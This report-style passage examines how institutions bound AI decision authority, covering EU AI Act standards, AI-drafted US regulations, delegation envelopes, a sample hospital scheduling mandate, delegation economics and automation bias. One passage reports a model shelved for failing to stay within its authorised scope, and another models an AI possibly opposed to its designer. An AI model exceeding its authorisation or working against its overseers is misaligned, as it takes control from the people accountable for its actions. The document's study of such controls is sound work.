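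*Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, a separate note by Veale, goes through the Commission's original proposal article by article. The proposal required developers to reduce risks until the remaining risk was "judged acceptable", but it did not specify whether to consider risks only to individuals or also to groups. Drafters of standards would also have to decide how to measure accuracy and whether a laboratory test was enough. Veale asks whether a confidence level of 80 per cent should be enough to trigger a red warning to the user. Suppose a standard required a warning whenever a system was less than 80 per cent sure of its answer. If the system's confidence was well calibrated, that threshold would imply that the drafters considered a missed error four times as bad as a needless warning. That ratio might suit software that sorts job applications but be far too low for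 software that looks for tumours.

Other critics doubt that standards bodies should handle fundamental rights at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) finds that these bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to do so. Gornet (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argues that technical standards can encourage good practice but cannot certify respect for rights, because violations depend on context and need a judge to assess them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) objects to who writes the standards, describing the participants as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The campaign group later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions.

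The European Commission defended the arrangement in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. Its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed every draft and found problems. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because its concept of risk differed from the law's. After the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, member states and the Parliament can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. On industry's role, the Commission argued that the work needs highly technical people, and cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

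The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is good evidence that the Commission's review can stop a technically respectable standard that has the wrong aim. The questionnaire is weaker evidence of balance, because the Commission admitted that it held no official statistics and the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The right to object doesn't resolve the complaint about a veto either, because the Commission still makes the final decision.

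Outsiders can comment on drafts during a public enquiry, but the committee's delays have made this less useful. A Council of the European Union timeline shows that the deadline for the standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026. Commission representatives blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows drafts that do well at the enquiry to skip the final vote, with drafters addressing any comments in the next version. A consumer group that spots a bad threshold may therefore see it take effect before anyone responds.

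The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published the reference, according to Digital Policy Alert. The consumer organisation ANEC says its experts contributed to the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, the procedures by which a company controls how it develops and maintains its AI. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company has the required procedures, but a company can follow them all and still accept too much risk.

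The standards closer to that question were not ready. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May. The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, was due to be published in January 2027, and the logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, in May 2027. The EU had meanwhile postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delayed standards as one reason.

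The dispute over secrecy also continued. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires disclosure of finished harmonised standards, which companies had usually had to buy. The ruling left open whether people may see the minutes or the names of participants. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that important issues remained about both, and her case page listed no outcome by 19 October. If the public cannot see why human drafters chose a threshold, an AI drafter could make the process more open if it logged each choice and its alternatives and someone published the log.

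### AI that drafts rules

Officials in the United States have already used AI to draft binding rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, which legal and policy experts usually do (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and, according to meeting notes, told colleagues, "We want good enough."

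A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety. The rule was still unpublished in January, and ProPublica did not name anyone who had approved it. Under the plan, staff would correct Gemini's drafts and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations. Zerzan wanted drafts to reach that office within 30 days of the original idea.

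Gemini formally has no decision authority in this process, because people must approve whatever it writes. But one employee understood the presenter to mean that staff would become proofreaders. A proofreader may notice a wrong citation but miss a test method that suits only large companies, or a default value that nobody has measured. There were also fewer people left who might notice such problems, because the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of the administration, including more than 100 lawyers.

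Agencies use the preambles of regulatory documents to explain their choices, and US law requires them to base rules on reasoned decision-making. The presenter was least worried about preambles, much of which he called "word salad". But if Gemini chooses a safety margin and then writes a plausible justification, a court reading the preamble may be reviewing reasons that no official considered.

Faster drafting could give officials several options to compare, as Boston's school committee could have compared timetables. If a draft takes 20 minutes, the department can have five in an afternoon, and an official can sign one and explain her choice in her own words.

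## Writing the mandate and its limits

An official can read a rule drafted by Gemini before signing it. When an AI has decision authority, nobody signs off on each decision, so people have to write down its limits before it starts. A hospital that finds operating theatre scheduling suitable for an AI still has to decide whether it needs one, which parts of the job to hand over, what the AI may do without approval, and when it must stop.

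### When an agent is justified

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, would make a team justify an AI agent before building it. By an agent they mean software that plans its own steps and acts in other computer systems. The team fills in an "Agency Justification Record", and a task is a strong candidate if it meets most of these criteria:

- Nobody can fix the steps or their order in advance.
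- The task depends on unstructured material, such as clinical notes.
- It requires action in several systems.
- People can check progress before harm occurs.
- Limits such as approvals and reversible actions can contain the harm.
- The agent should beat a simpler alternative by a margin that the team states beforehand.

Any one of four findings rules out an agent, however many criteria the task meets: nobody can verify the outcomes, a fixed workflow already does the job adequately, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents only because the design looks neat.

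Arora and colleagues reject an agent for reviewing code because the steps are well defined and a simpler program would do, even though developers could easily check its comments and undo them. They accept an agent for coordinating hospital discharges if it cuts delays and medication errors by at least 20 per cent over 90 patient episodes.

Ninety episodes are too few to judge whether the agent reduces medication errors. If one episode in ten used to involve an error, the hospital would expect nine in 90, and the agent would pass with seven or fewer. An agent that changed nothing would pass about 31 per cent of the time.

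The discharge example also shows that the rule against high-stakes actions cannot apply to a whole job, since sending a patient home too early can kill them. Arora and colleagues instead forbid the agent to sign discharge orders or change standing medication orders.

Theatre scheduling would probably fail this test, because the data are structured and a conventional optimisation program can handle them. The hospital could still give that program decision authority, just as Surtrac controls traffic lights without being an agent in this sense. Arora and colleagues developed their criteria with two senior practitioners and have not yet tested them on real systems.

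### Dividing the job until people can check each part

Tomašev and colleagues propose *contract-first decomposition*, a rule for dividing a job. The delegator may hand over a task only if there is a precise way to verify its result. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every piece can be verified with an available check, such as an automated test. The delegator may assign some pieces to people.

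A hospital that tells an AI to "make better use of the operating theatres" has no precise way to check the result. The hospital can split the job into forecasting how long each operation will take, assigning theatres and start times, and deciding which patients should go first. Staff can compare the forecasts with the theatre log the same evening, and judge the assignments by alternating the AI's schedules with their own.

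Deciding the order of patients needs to be split further. Software can calculate how long each patient has waited, and anyone can check the calculation. But someone must still decide whether a man in severe pain should go ahead of a woman who has waited twice as long. Splitting that decision further would not make it verifiable, so it stays with the surgeons.

Parts of a plan that each pass their own check can still fail in combination. Eight operating theatres might each have a schedule without gaps or overruns, yet all finish an operation at 11 o'clock, when the recovery ward has six free beds. The hospital therefore needs to check the combined schedule as well. Specifying and checking also cost money, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that this overhead can exceed the value of delegating short, low-risk tasks.

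### The delegation envelope

Once the hospital has chosen a task, it must define what the AI may do within it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term *delegation envelope* for the set of actions an AI may take without asking. The envelope is defined by four "contracts", written conditions covering meaning, evidence, method and authority.

Their example is a request to rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved.

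- *Meaning* (the semantic contract) identifies the traveller, the trip, the arrival deadline and what counts as success.
- *Evidence* (the evidentiary contract) limits the AI to the current booking, the current travel policy and flight availability less than 15 minutes old.
- *Method* (the procedural contract) sets the steps, such as checking the policy before searching for flights, and releasing a held fare if approval fails.
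- *Authority* (the institutional contract) lets the AI act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin and below a set increase in fare.

An AI could find the cheapest suitable flight and still break one of these conditions, for instance by relying on last year's travel policy. Armesto and Kolb use the term *misclosure* for an answer that looks good but that the institution cannot accept. More computing time would not help, because the AI has already solved the problem it was working on.

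Formally, let A be the set of actions available to the AI and K the four contracts. The envelope is

D(K) = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}.

The four Greek letters stand for yes-or-no tests of meaning, evidence, method and authority, and ∧ means "and". An action lies inside the envelope only if it passes all four. The AI may act inside the envelope and must ask at its boundary. Outside it, the AI must either refer the matter to a person or do nothing.

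Sometimes software can only estimate whether an action passes, for example when it has to interpret a surgeon's note. Armesto and Kolb then let the AI act only if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a)),

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. The hospital might require 90 per cent confidence to move an operation by ten minutes and 99 per cent to change the equipment. If the AI is 98 per cent sure of each condition, and the four are independent, it is only about 92 per cent sure of all of them together. It could move the operation but not change the equipment. To reach 99 per cent overall, it would need about 99.75 per cent on each.

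This rule depends on the accuracy of the AI's estimates. An AI that reports 99 per cent confidence but is right only 90 per cent of the time will make changes it should have referred to someone. A hospital can avoid much of this problem by writing conditions that ordinary software can test exactly, such as the age of a roster or the length of a delay.

A mandate can allow the AI to take certain steps individually but forbid them in combination. Armesto and Kolb describe an organisation that lets someone draft a payment instruction or approve a payment, but not do both in the same transaction. They therefore add a test of the whole sequence that covers the order of steps, the separation of duties and the accumulated risk. In a hospital, five 30-minute delays may each be allowed, but together they leave a patient fasting for an extra two and a half hours, so the limit should apply to her total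 delay.

If the set of possible actions stays the same, stricter conditions can only narrow the AI's authority. But if the hospital connects the scheduling program to its text-message system, the AI can take new actions even though no condition has changed. The hospital should treat such a connection as a new grant of authority.

*Toward a Science of Intent* is a conceptual paper and reports no trial. Both its authors are executives at a company that develops two of the paper's example systems. They specify that "authorised" means only that an action complies with the institution's policy, which may itself be bad. The framework is useful to a hospital because it turns a vague grant of authority into conditions someone can inspect, and this usefulness does not depend on their untested predictions about performance.

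### A sample mandate

The mandate below is for a hospital with eight theatres for planned operations. The figures are illustrative, and the board would choose its own after seeing how they would have changed past schedules.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task and term | Schedule planned operations for twelve months. The authority then ends unless the board renews it. |
| Measure | Minimise daily points: 2 for each minute of overtime, 1 for each idle minute, 300 for each same-day cancellation. |
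| Evidence | Use the waiting list, staff roster, recovery-bed count and theatre log, none more than 15 minutes old. Receive no information about who pays for an operation. |
| The AI decides alone | Until 5 p.m. the day before: each patient's theatre and start time. On the day: changes that keep the surgeon and move the patient by no more than 60 minutes in total. |
| The AI must ask the duty manager | Before any longer move, change of surgeon, cancellation, or change that adds more than 30 minutes of overtime. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the existing schedule stands. |
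| The AI must never | Change a patient's clinical priority, use a theatre that staff have reserved for emergencies, alter its own measure or limits, or pass its authority to other software. |
| The AI must stop | If it cannot refresh old data within ten minutes, fails three times to find a valid schedule, finds emergencies in more than two of the eight theatres, or receives a stop order from the manager. |
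| After stopping | The last published schedule stays in force. The manager receives it with a list of unavailable rooms and unresolved problems. |
| Checks | Staff write the schedule in randomly chosen weeks. Software logs every change and its reason, and an analyst reviews 50 random changes a month. |
| Updates | Each new version must pass tests of every limit above before the hospital uses it. |

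Arora and colleagues recommend three levels of authority, under which an AI acts alone, asks first or never acts. They also want designers to specify when the AI must give up, because telling it to keep trying is also a choice about how it should behave. In their example of discharging a patient, the AI stops if data missing from the patient's chart have not arrived within two hours.

One afternoon shows how the clauses work together. An operation in theatre 3 overruns by 70 minutes. The last patient there was due to start at 3.40 p.m. and needs 80 minutes, so she would now finish at 6.10 p.m., 70 minutes after closing. Theatre 5 is free for the last 90 minutes of the day, and her surgeon is available. Keeping her in theatre 3 would add 140 penalty points for overtime and 90 for leaving theatre 5 empty, 230 in total. If she moves to theatre 5, each theatre has ten idle minutes and the total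 is 20. She keeps her surgeon and her start time, so the AI can make the change alone.

On another day no second theatre is free, and the last operation would take 160 minutes, all of it overtime. Going ahead adds 320 points and cancelling adds 300. An AI that only minimised points would cancel. Under the mandate it must ask the manager, who may know that the hospital has already cancelled this patient's operation twice.

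The hospital could move more decisions onto the "must ask" list for safety, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without really checking them. If the AI makes 40 changes a day and each approval takes three minutes, approving them all would take the manager two hours a day. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting routine changes through and requiring the person to give reasons when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

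The analyst can measure whether the AI asks at the right times. If 100 of 1,000 changes require approval, and the AI asks about 80 of those and 90 others, it has made 20 changes without authority and interrupted the manager needlessly 90 times. Armesto and Kolb recommend tracking both errors together, because an AI that asked about everything would never exceed its authority but would be useless.

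They also suggest testing the limits before launch by changing one condition and leaving the rest of the task looking normal. Testers might log the program in under a role that can only propose changes, or give it yesterday's roster under today's date. In the roster test, the program fails if it produces a schedule from the old roster, even an excellent one.

### How much discretion to allow

The sample mandate lets the AI move a patient by up to 60 minutes, but the limit could as easily have been 20 or 180. Economists study such limits in the theory of *optimal delegation*. A principal, who has authority but lacks information, lets a better-informed agent choose from a permitted set of decisions. A larger set lets the agent use more of what it knows, but also gives it more room to pursue its own aims where they differ from the principal's. Bengt Holmström, who later developed the multitask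 model with Milgrom, introduced the problem in 1977.

A hospital, for example, has to decide how much spare time to leave after an operation. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. The AI can work it out from the patient's records, but the managers cannot. However, the AI prefers 18 minutes more than the right amount, perhaps because its designers gave overruns too much weight. On a scale where 60 minutes is 1, the right choice θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the AI prefers θ + b, with b = 0.3. The hospital's loss is the square of the error.

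1. With full delegation, the AI always chooses θ + b. The error is always b, so the loss is b², or 0.090.
2. With no delegation, the hospital's best fixed choice is one half. The expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or 0.083.
3. With a cap c, the AI chooses θ + b as long as that is below c, and otherwise chooses c. The expected loss is b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.
4. The derivative of that loss with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)². It equals zero when c = 1 − b, which is the best cap for b up to 0.5.
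5. Substituting this cap gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³. For b = 0.3 that is 0.090 − 0.036, or 0.054.

The hospital should therefore forbid the AI from booking more than 42 minutes. When the right amount is below 24 minutes, the AI books 18 minutes too many. When it is above 24, the AI always books 42, which is the average of the right amounts in those cases. The hospital accepts the extra 18 minutes in simple cases because it benefits from the AI's knowledge there. In difficult cases, it accepts the errors of a fixed booking to limit the AI's bias.

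| AI's bias, b | Loss, full delegation | Loss, no delegation | Best cap | Loss under best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.5 the AI always chooses the cap, so the hospital might as well decide for itself.

Later economists asked when a simple range of permitted choices is best. According to Ball and Gao's *Benefiting from Bias* (2023), Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that a range is best as long as the agent's bias does not vary too much with the circumstances. If the bias varies a lot, the principal should offer just two options. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extended the analysis to more general preferences and found that a range is best when the agent's aims are close enough to the principal's.

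Ball and Gao consider the case where the agent has to work to find out the right choice. The principal can then gain by forbidding the choice the agent would prefer without investigating, along with others near it, because this gives the agent more reason to investigate. This could matter for a supplier that pays for every calculation its AI runs. If the supplier could always book 30 minutes, it would save money by not reading the patient's records.

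The theory assumes an agent that anticipates the rules. For a fixed program with a known bias, correcting the output is better than capping it. If a scheduling program always adds 18 minutes, the hospital can subtract 18 minutes from its answers and get what it wants. A human agent who expected the subtraction would ask for 18 minutes more, and a program that learns to raise its score, or a supplier that retunes the program, might do the same.

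Often nobody knows the AI's bias. If the hospital caps spare time at 42 minutes and the AI has no bias, the cap causes a loss of 0.009. If the bias is 30 minutes, the loss is 0.101, which is worse than not delegating. If the AI prefers too little spare time, the cap has no effect and the hospital needs a minimum. A permitted range of 18 to 42 minutes would protect the hospital against an 18-minute bias in either direction, but would cause a loss of 0.018 if the AI is unbiased.

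If the hospital can put probabilities on the possible biases, it can still choose a sensible cap. In this example, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², as long as no possible bias exceeds the cap. If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the best cap is 0.64, or about 38 minutes.

*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) examines whether a principal can do better by offering an agent a choice of rules instead of a single rule. It assumes that the agent prefers higher decisions than the principal does, but the principal does not know by how much. If the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough, one cap for everyone is best. Otherwise it helps to offer both a moderate range and a set that allows more extreme decisions but omits those in the middle. Less biased agents choose the extreme set because they are willing to use both its low and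 high options. This works only if agents consistently choose what suits them. A hospital could offer such a menu to competing suppliers, but it has little reason to expect a scheduling program's choice to reveal its bias.

### Limiting what the AI knows

A hospital can also limit an AI by withholding information. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies this approach for an AI that might be working against its user. In the paper's model, a designer must decide which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each patient group would benefit, but not which patients.

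The AI does know how the available patient data relate to benefit. It is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed, and the designer cannot tell which. The designer can set a quota, which fixes the share of each group to treat while the AI chooses the patients. The designer can also limit how much the data reveal about a patient's chance of benefit. The designer then weighs the best possible result against the worst.

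In their example, 80 of 180 patients would benefit, and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best.

| | Unrestricted data, 80 patients treated | Restricted data, 30 patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 80 benefit: +80 | 30 benefit: +30 |
| Worst case | None benefits: −80 | 10 benefit, 20 do not: −10 |
| Weighted result | −20 | +5 |

With unrestricted data, this designer does better by treating nobody, which gives a result of zero. In the second column, the AI cannot use the data to identify patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefit, though it may be able to identify patients who are certain to benefit. Even a hostile AI therefore cannot find 30 patients who would all be harmed.

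Fudenberg and Liang prove that a quota alone never improves the tradeoff between risk and reward. If the data are unrestricted, each extra unit of gain in the best case adds a unit of loss in the worst case. Restricting the data improves the tradeoff, and the best restriction is one-sided. In a group where treatment usually fails, the AI may receive data that identify clear beneficiaries, but the designer may need to limit data that identify people who would be harmed. The reverse applies in a group where treatment usually works.

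They also find that the designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the chance of benefit is closest to a half. In their example with three age groups, a designer who becomes more cautious stops relying on the AI first for the group with a success rate of 1/10, then for the one at 7/10, and finally for the one at 4/9.

In one variation, the AI only reports probabilities, and the designer treats everyone whose reported chance of benefit is at least 50%. The designer never does better than with a quota, and may do worse, because a hostile AI can influence how many people receive treatment as well as which ones. Always following an AI's advice can therefore be riskier than giving it decision authority with a firm limit.

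The model has large gaps, several of which Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge. It treats the AI as either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed, though real systems may be partly aligned. The designer decides once and never learns from the results, so the model describes the day of launch better than the months afterwards, when a hospital would have a track record. The model also lets the designer choose how revealing the data are. In practice, a hospital would have to study how test results relate to benefit before it could be sure that no combination of them identifies patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefit, and the model assumes the hospital does not know that relationship.

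The sample mandate applies a simple version of the idea by withholding information about who pays. Without that information, the AI cannot directly favour private patients, even if its supplier wants it to. An address might still indicate who pays, so the hospital should remove addresses too unless scheduling requires them.

### Leaving the domain safely

The hospital chose these limits for ordinary days and also needs a plan for unusual ones. Automated driving offers a precedent. SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, which can include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. A system might be designed only for motorways in daylight.

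SAE's standard also separates cars by what happens when the system can no longer drive. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals, while at Level 4 the car must reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help, for example by stopping at the roadside.

A boundary of this kind is useful only if the system can detect it. A car can test whether its sensors have at least 100 metres of visibility, but not whether the weather is "bad". For the same reason, the sample mandate uses the number of theatres in use for emergencies rather than referring to "unusually busy days". A small separate program should count the theatres, so that a fault in the scheduler doesn't also disable the alarm.

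Some changes will not match any condition on the list. A hospital can catch some of them by comparing forecasts with results. If the last 20 operations have run an average of 30 minutes over forecast, the scheduler should stop, even if nobody yet knows that a new anaesthetic is the cause.

The fallback must also be safe in the conditions under which it starts. Stopping is usually the safest thing a car can do, but not in the fast lane of a motorway. Keeping the last published schedule is sensible after a network failure, but it won't work if two of the scheduled theatres have lost power, so the manager also needs a list of unavailable rooms. She also needs enough time to take over, and a handover at 7.50 a.m. leaves her ten minutes before the first patients go in.

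She must also still know how to write a schedule. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people who step in only for emergencies will lose the skills that emergencies require, and suggest giving them some routine work that an AI could have done. The randomly chosen weeks in which staff write the schedule would give them that practice and give the hospital the comparison it needs.

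## How the boundary moves after launch

A hospital's scheduling program can stay within its written mandate for a year and still end up deciding more than the board intended. The duty manager may have stopped reading the requests she approves, or the finance office may have found a new use for the program's forecasts. This is *scope creep*, growth in what a system decides in practice without a new decision to grant it that authority. A boundary can move in at least five ways, each of which leaves a detectable sign.

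| How the boundary moves | Example in the hospital | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop disagreeing, so advice becomes the decision | The manager approves every request | Staff approve faster and miss errors that testers have planted |
| Someone reuses an output for a second purpose | The finance office rates surgeons by their forecast operating times | A new user or data feed appears in the access records |
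| The measured part of a task comes to define the whole | A "good schedule" comes to mean only one with few idle minutes | Staff still record other information, but it no longer changes any result |
| A law or target enlarges the domain | A ministry orders hospitals to automate half of their decisions | The list of automated decisions grows, but nobody tests whether the new ones qualify |
| The system acts beyond its authorisation | The program cancels an operation without asking | A separate log shows an action outside the delegation envelope |

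A system that acts beyond its authorisation crosses the written boundary without moving it. OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. A hospital should use separate software to keep the log and to count the theatres in use for emergencies.

A new law is different again, because a parliament that knowingly lets an AI decide more has made a new decision. Whether that counts as creep depends on how openly parliament did it.

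### Function creep and open reform

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops examines what people mean when they complain that a technology has crept. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system, which is open to dispute for that reason. The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. The change must alter the kind of thing the system does, and people must have failed to notice or admit this.

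Koops writes that part of the concern with creep is that nobody has sufficiently acknowledged the change as one that needs discussion. This failure separates creep from innovation. A change can be large and still not be creep if its sponsors announce it and let others argue about it.

Suppose the finance office has begun to rate surgeons using the program's forecasts for booking theatres, with no change to the code. The program forecasts that one surgeon's operations will average 110 minutes and another's 80, and the theatre log shows that both forecasts are accurate. They are excellent for booking theatres, but the first surgeon takes the patients with complications, so the rating rewards the second for avoiding difficult patients. The program's track record doesn't show whether its forecasts are a fair way to rate surgeons. If the finance director had proposed the rating at a board meeting,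 a surgeon would probably have raised this objection quickly.

Koops proposes a similar remedy. According to the researcher Kornweitz's summary in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an organisation should regularly assess what its system is doing, discuss the effects, and either argue that a change fits the system's purpose or take steps to make it more acceptable. European data protection law similarly requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not process it in ways incompatible with them. Other legal scholars have suggested software that pauses when a new use might be incompatible and waits for a person to approve it.

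Kornweitz doubts that this can work as intended. He argues that people build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is normal for them and calling it an exception gives a false impression of control. Pausing a system can also hurt people, such as someone waiting for it to issue an identity document. In his example of a harmful change, the software did nothing new. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies, although Palantir reportedly had no access to the personal data.

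I think Kornweitz is right that people writing a mandate should expect attempts at reuse. That makes a list of permitted uses more valuable, because each new request can be compared with it. Outsiders also need to see the list. In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a check of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. According to iTnews, only four disclosed on their websites that they automated decisions, and none had published a policy on how they did it. People outside the other 19 agencies would have had trouble noticing if the boundary had moved.

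### When reviewers stop disagreeing

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It matters here because many institutions formally keep decision authority with a person who approves an AI's recommendations.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect on 27 radiologists in 2023. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and sorted them into standard risk categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to about 46 per cent.

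Training does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received sound advice throughout, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. If the errors had no effect on the three sound cases, accuracy on the faulty ones was about 23 points lower than in the first group. The trial was small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient.

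Reviewers do not always defer to an algorithm. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites research showing that people may reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and other research showing that they give advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands, partly with civil servants, and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. An institution therefore has to measure how often its own reviewers defer.

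The organization also has to measure whether reviewers improve decisions when they disagree with the AI. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was better than the people. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, concludes from this that managers should find out when their intervention adds value and when it hinders. A reviewer who overrides a good scheduling program every day may be making the schedule worse.

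When a reviewer rejects fewer of an AI program's requests over time, the program may have improved, or the reviewer may be checking less carefully. Suppose a hospital's duty manager rejects 60 of the program's 1,000 requests in January and six in December. The hospital can find out why by planting 40 bad requests among the real ones in each of those months and cancelling any she approves. If she catches 36 in January but only 12 in December, she is checking less carefully.

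She may also have had no choice. A reviewer with 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say a reviewer needs the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output. Without them, the review becomes a rubber stamp. Their paper proposes research, and they admit that nobody yet knows how common this is outside the laboratory.

Information can also disappear before it reaches the director. Suppose an analyst writes that demand for hip operations will rise by 10 per cent if a neighbouring hospital closes its unit. An AI summary mentions the condition in its last line, a manager's briefing drops that line, and the director approves a new operating theatre, expecting demand to rise by 10 per cent. Nobody has made an obvious error. Hill calls this *qualification attrition*. His theory, for which he has not yet gathered data, predicts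 that a decision can fail in this way even when each person relied on the AI sensibly. Evidence of this would be a caveat that appears in the analysis but not in the paper the director signed.

### Australia's aged-care assessments

In Australia, reviewers kept disagreeing with an algorithm but lost the power to act on their disagreement. On 1 November 2025 the country began Support at Home, a programme that funds care for older people who want to stay out of nursing homes. An assessor visits each person and records their needs in the Integrated Assessment Tool software. Two algorithms then determine, among other things, the person's funding level and priority in the queue, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) lists eight ongoing funding levels.

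According to an internal note in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials called assessment delegates approve services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decide the level under section 78. But they must follow the "criteria, methods or procedures" that the rules prescribe. If the rules prescribe an algorithm and its output, the official cannot decide differently, so the algorithm has the decision authority, as this report uses the term, even though the decision is made in the official's name.

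HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors were promised the ability to apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's results, but that this ability had been removed by the launch without public consultation or an announcement. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of what the group had meant to build. A Senate inquiry later heard that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year and a half before the launch, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* The change closely fits Koops's definition because the tool went from supporting a judgment to replacing it, and the people affected had no chance to argue about it beforehand.

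Complaints followed quickly. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and received a lower level of support than before. Aged Care Guide reports that by about June 2026 the department had received 989 requests for internal review, compared with 170 in all of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of the 989.

| Result of review | Requests |
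|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained in the published breakdown | 65 |

The department changed 132 decisions, which was 59 per cent of the 224 it either affirmed or altered and 22 per cent of the 606 requests it finalised. Critics could cite the first figure and the department the second, but neither gives the tool's error rate, because reviews, like appeals, produce selective labels, and some changes may have corrected information an assessor entered. The jump in requests is also hard to interpret without knowing how many more assessments took place. The jump was still a good reason to investigate, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, had confirmed in April that he was doing so. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners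 welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry.

The government defended the algorithm by saying that people remained involved. In February the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that it "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). That describes the process accurately but doesn't answer the complaint, which was about what happens when an assessor who has entered everything correctly thinks the result is wrong. One case for removing an override is consistency, since two people with the same needs should not get different funding because one had a generous assessor. But officials' overrides can be counted and audited, so a ban is not the only way to get consistency.

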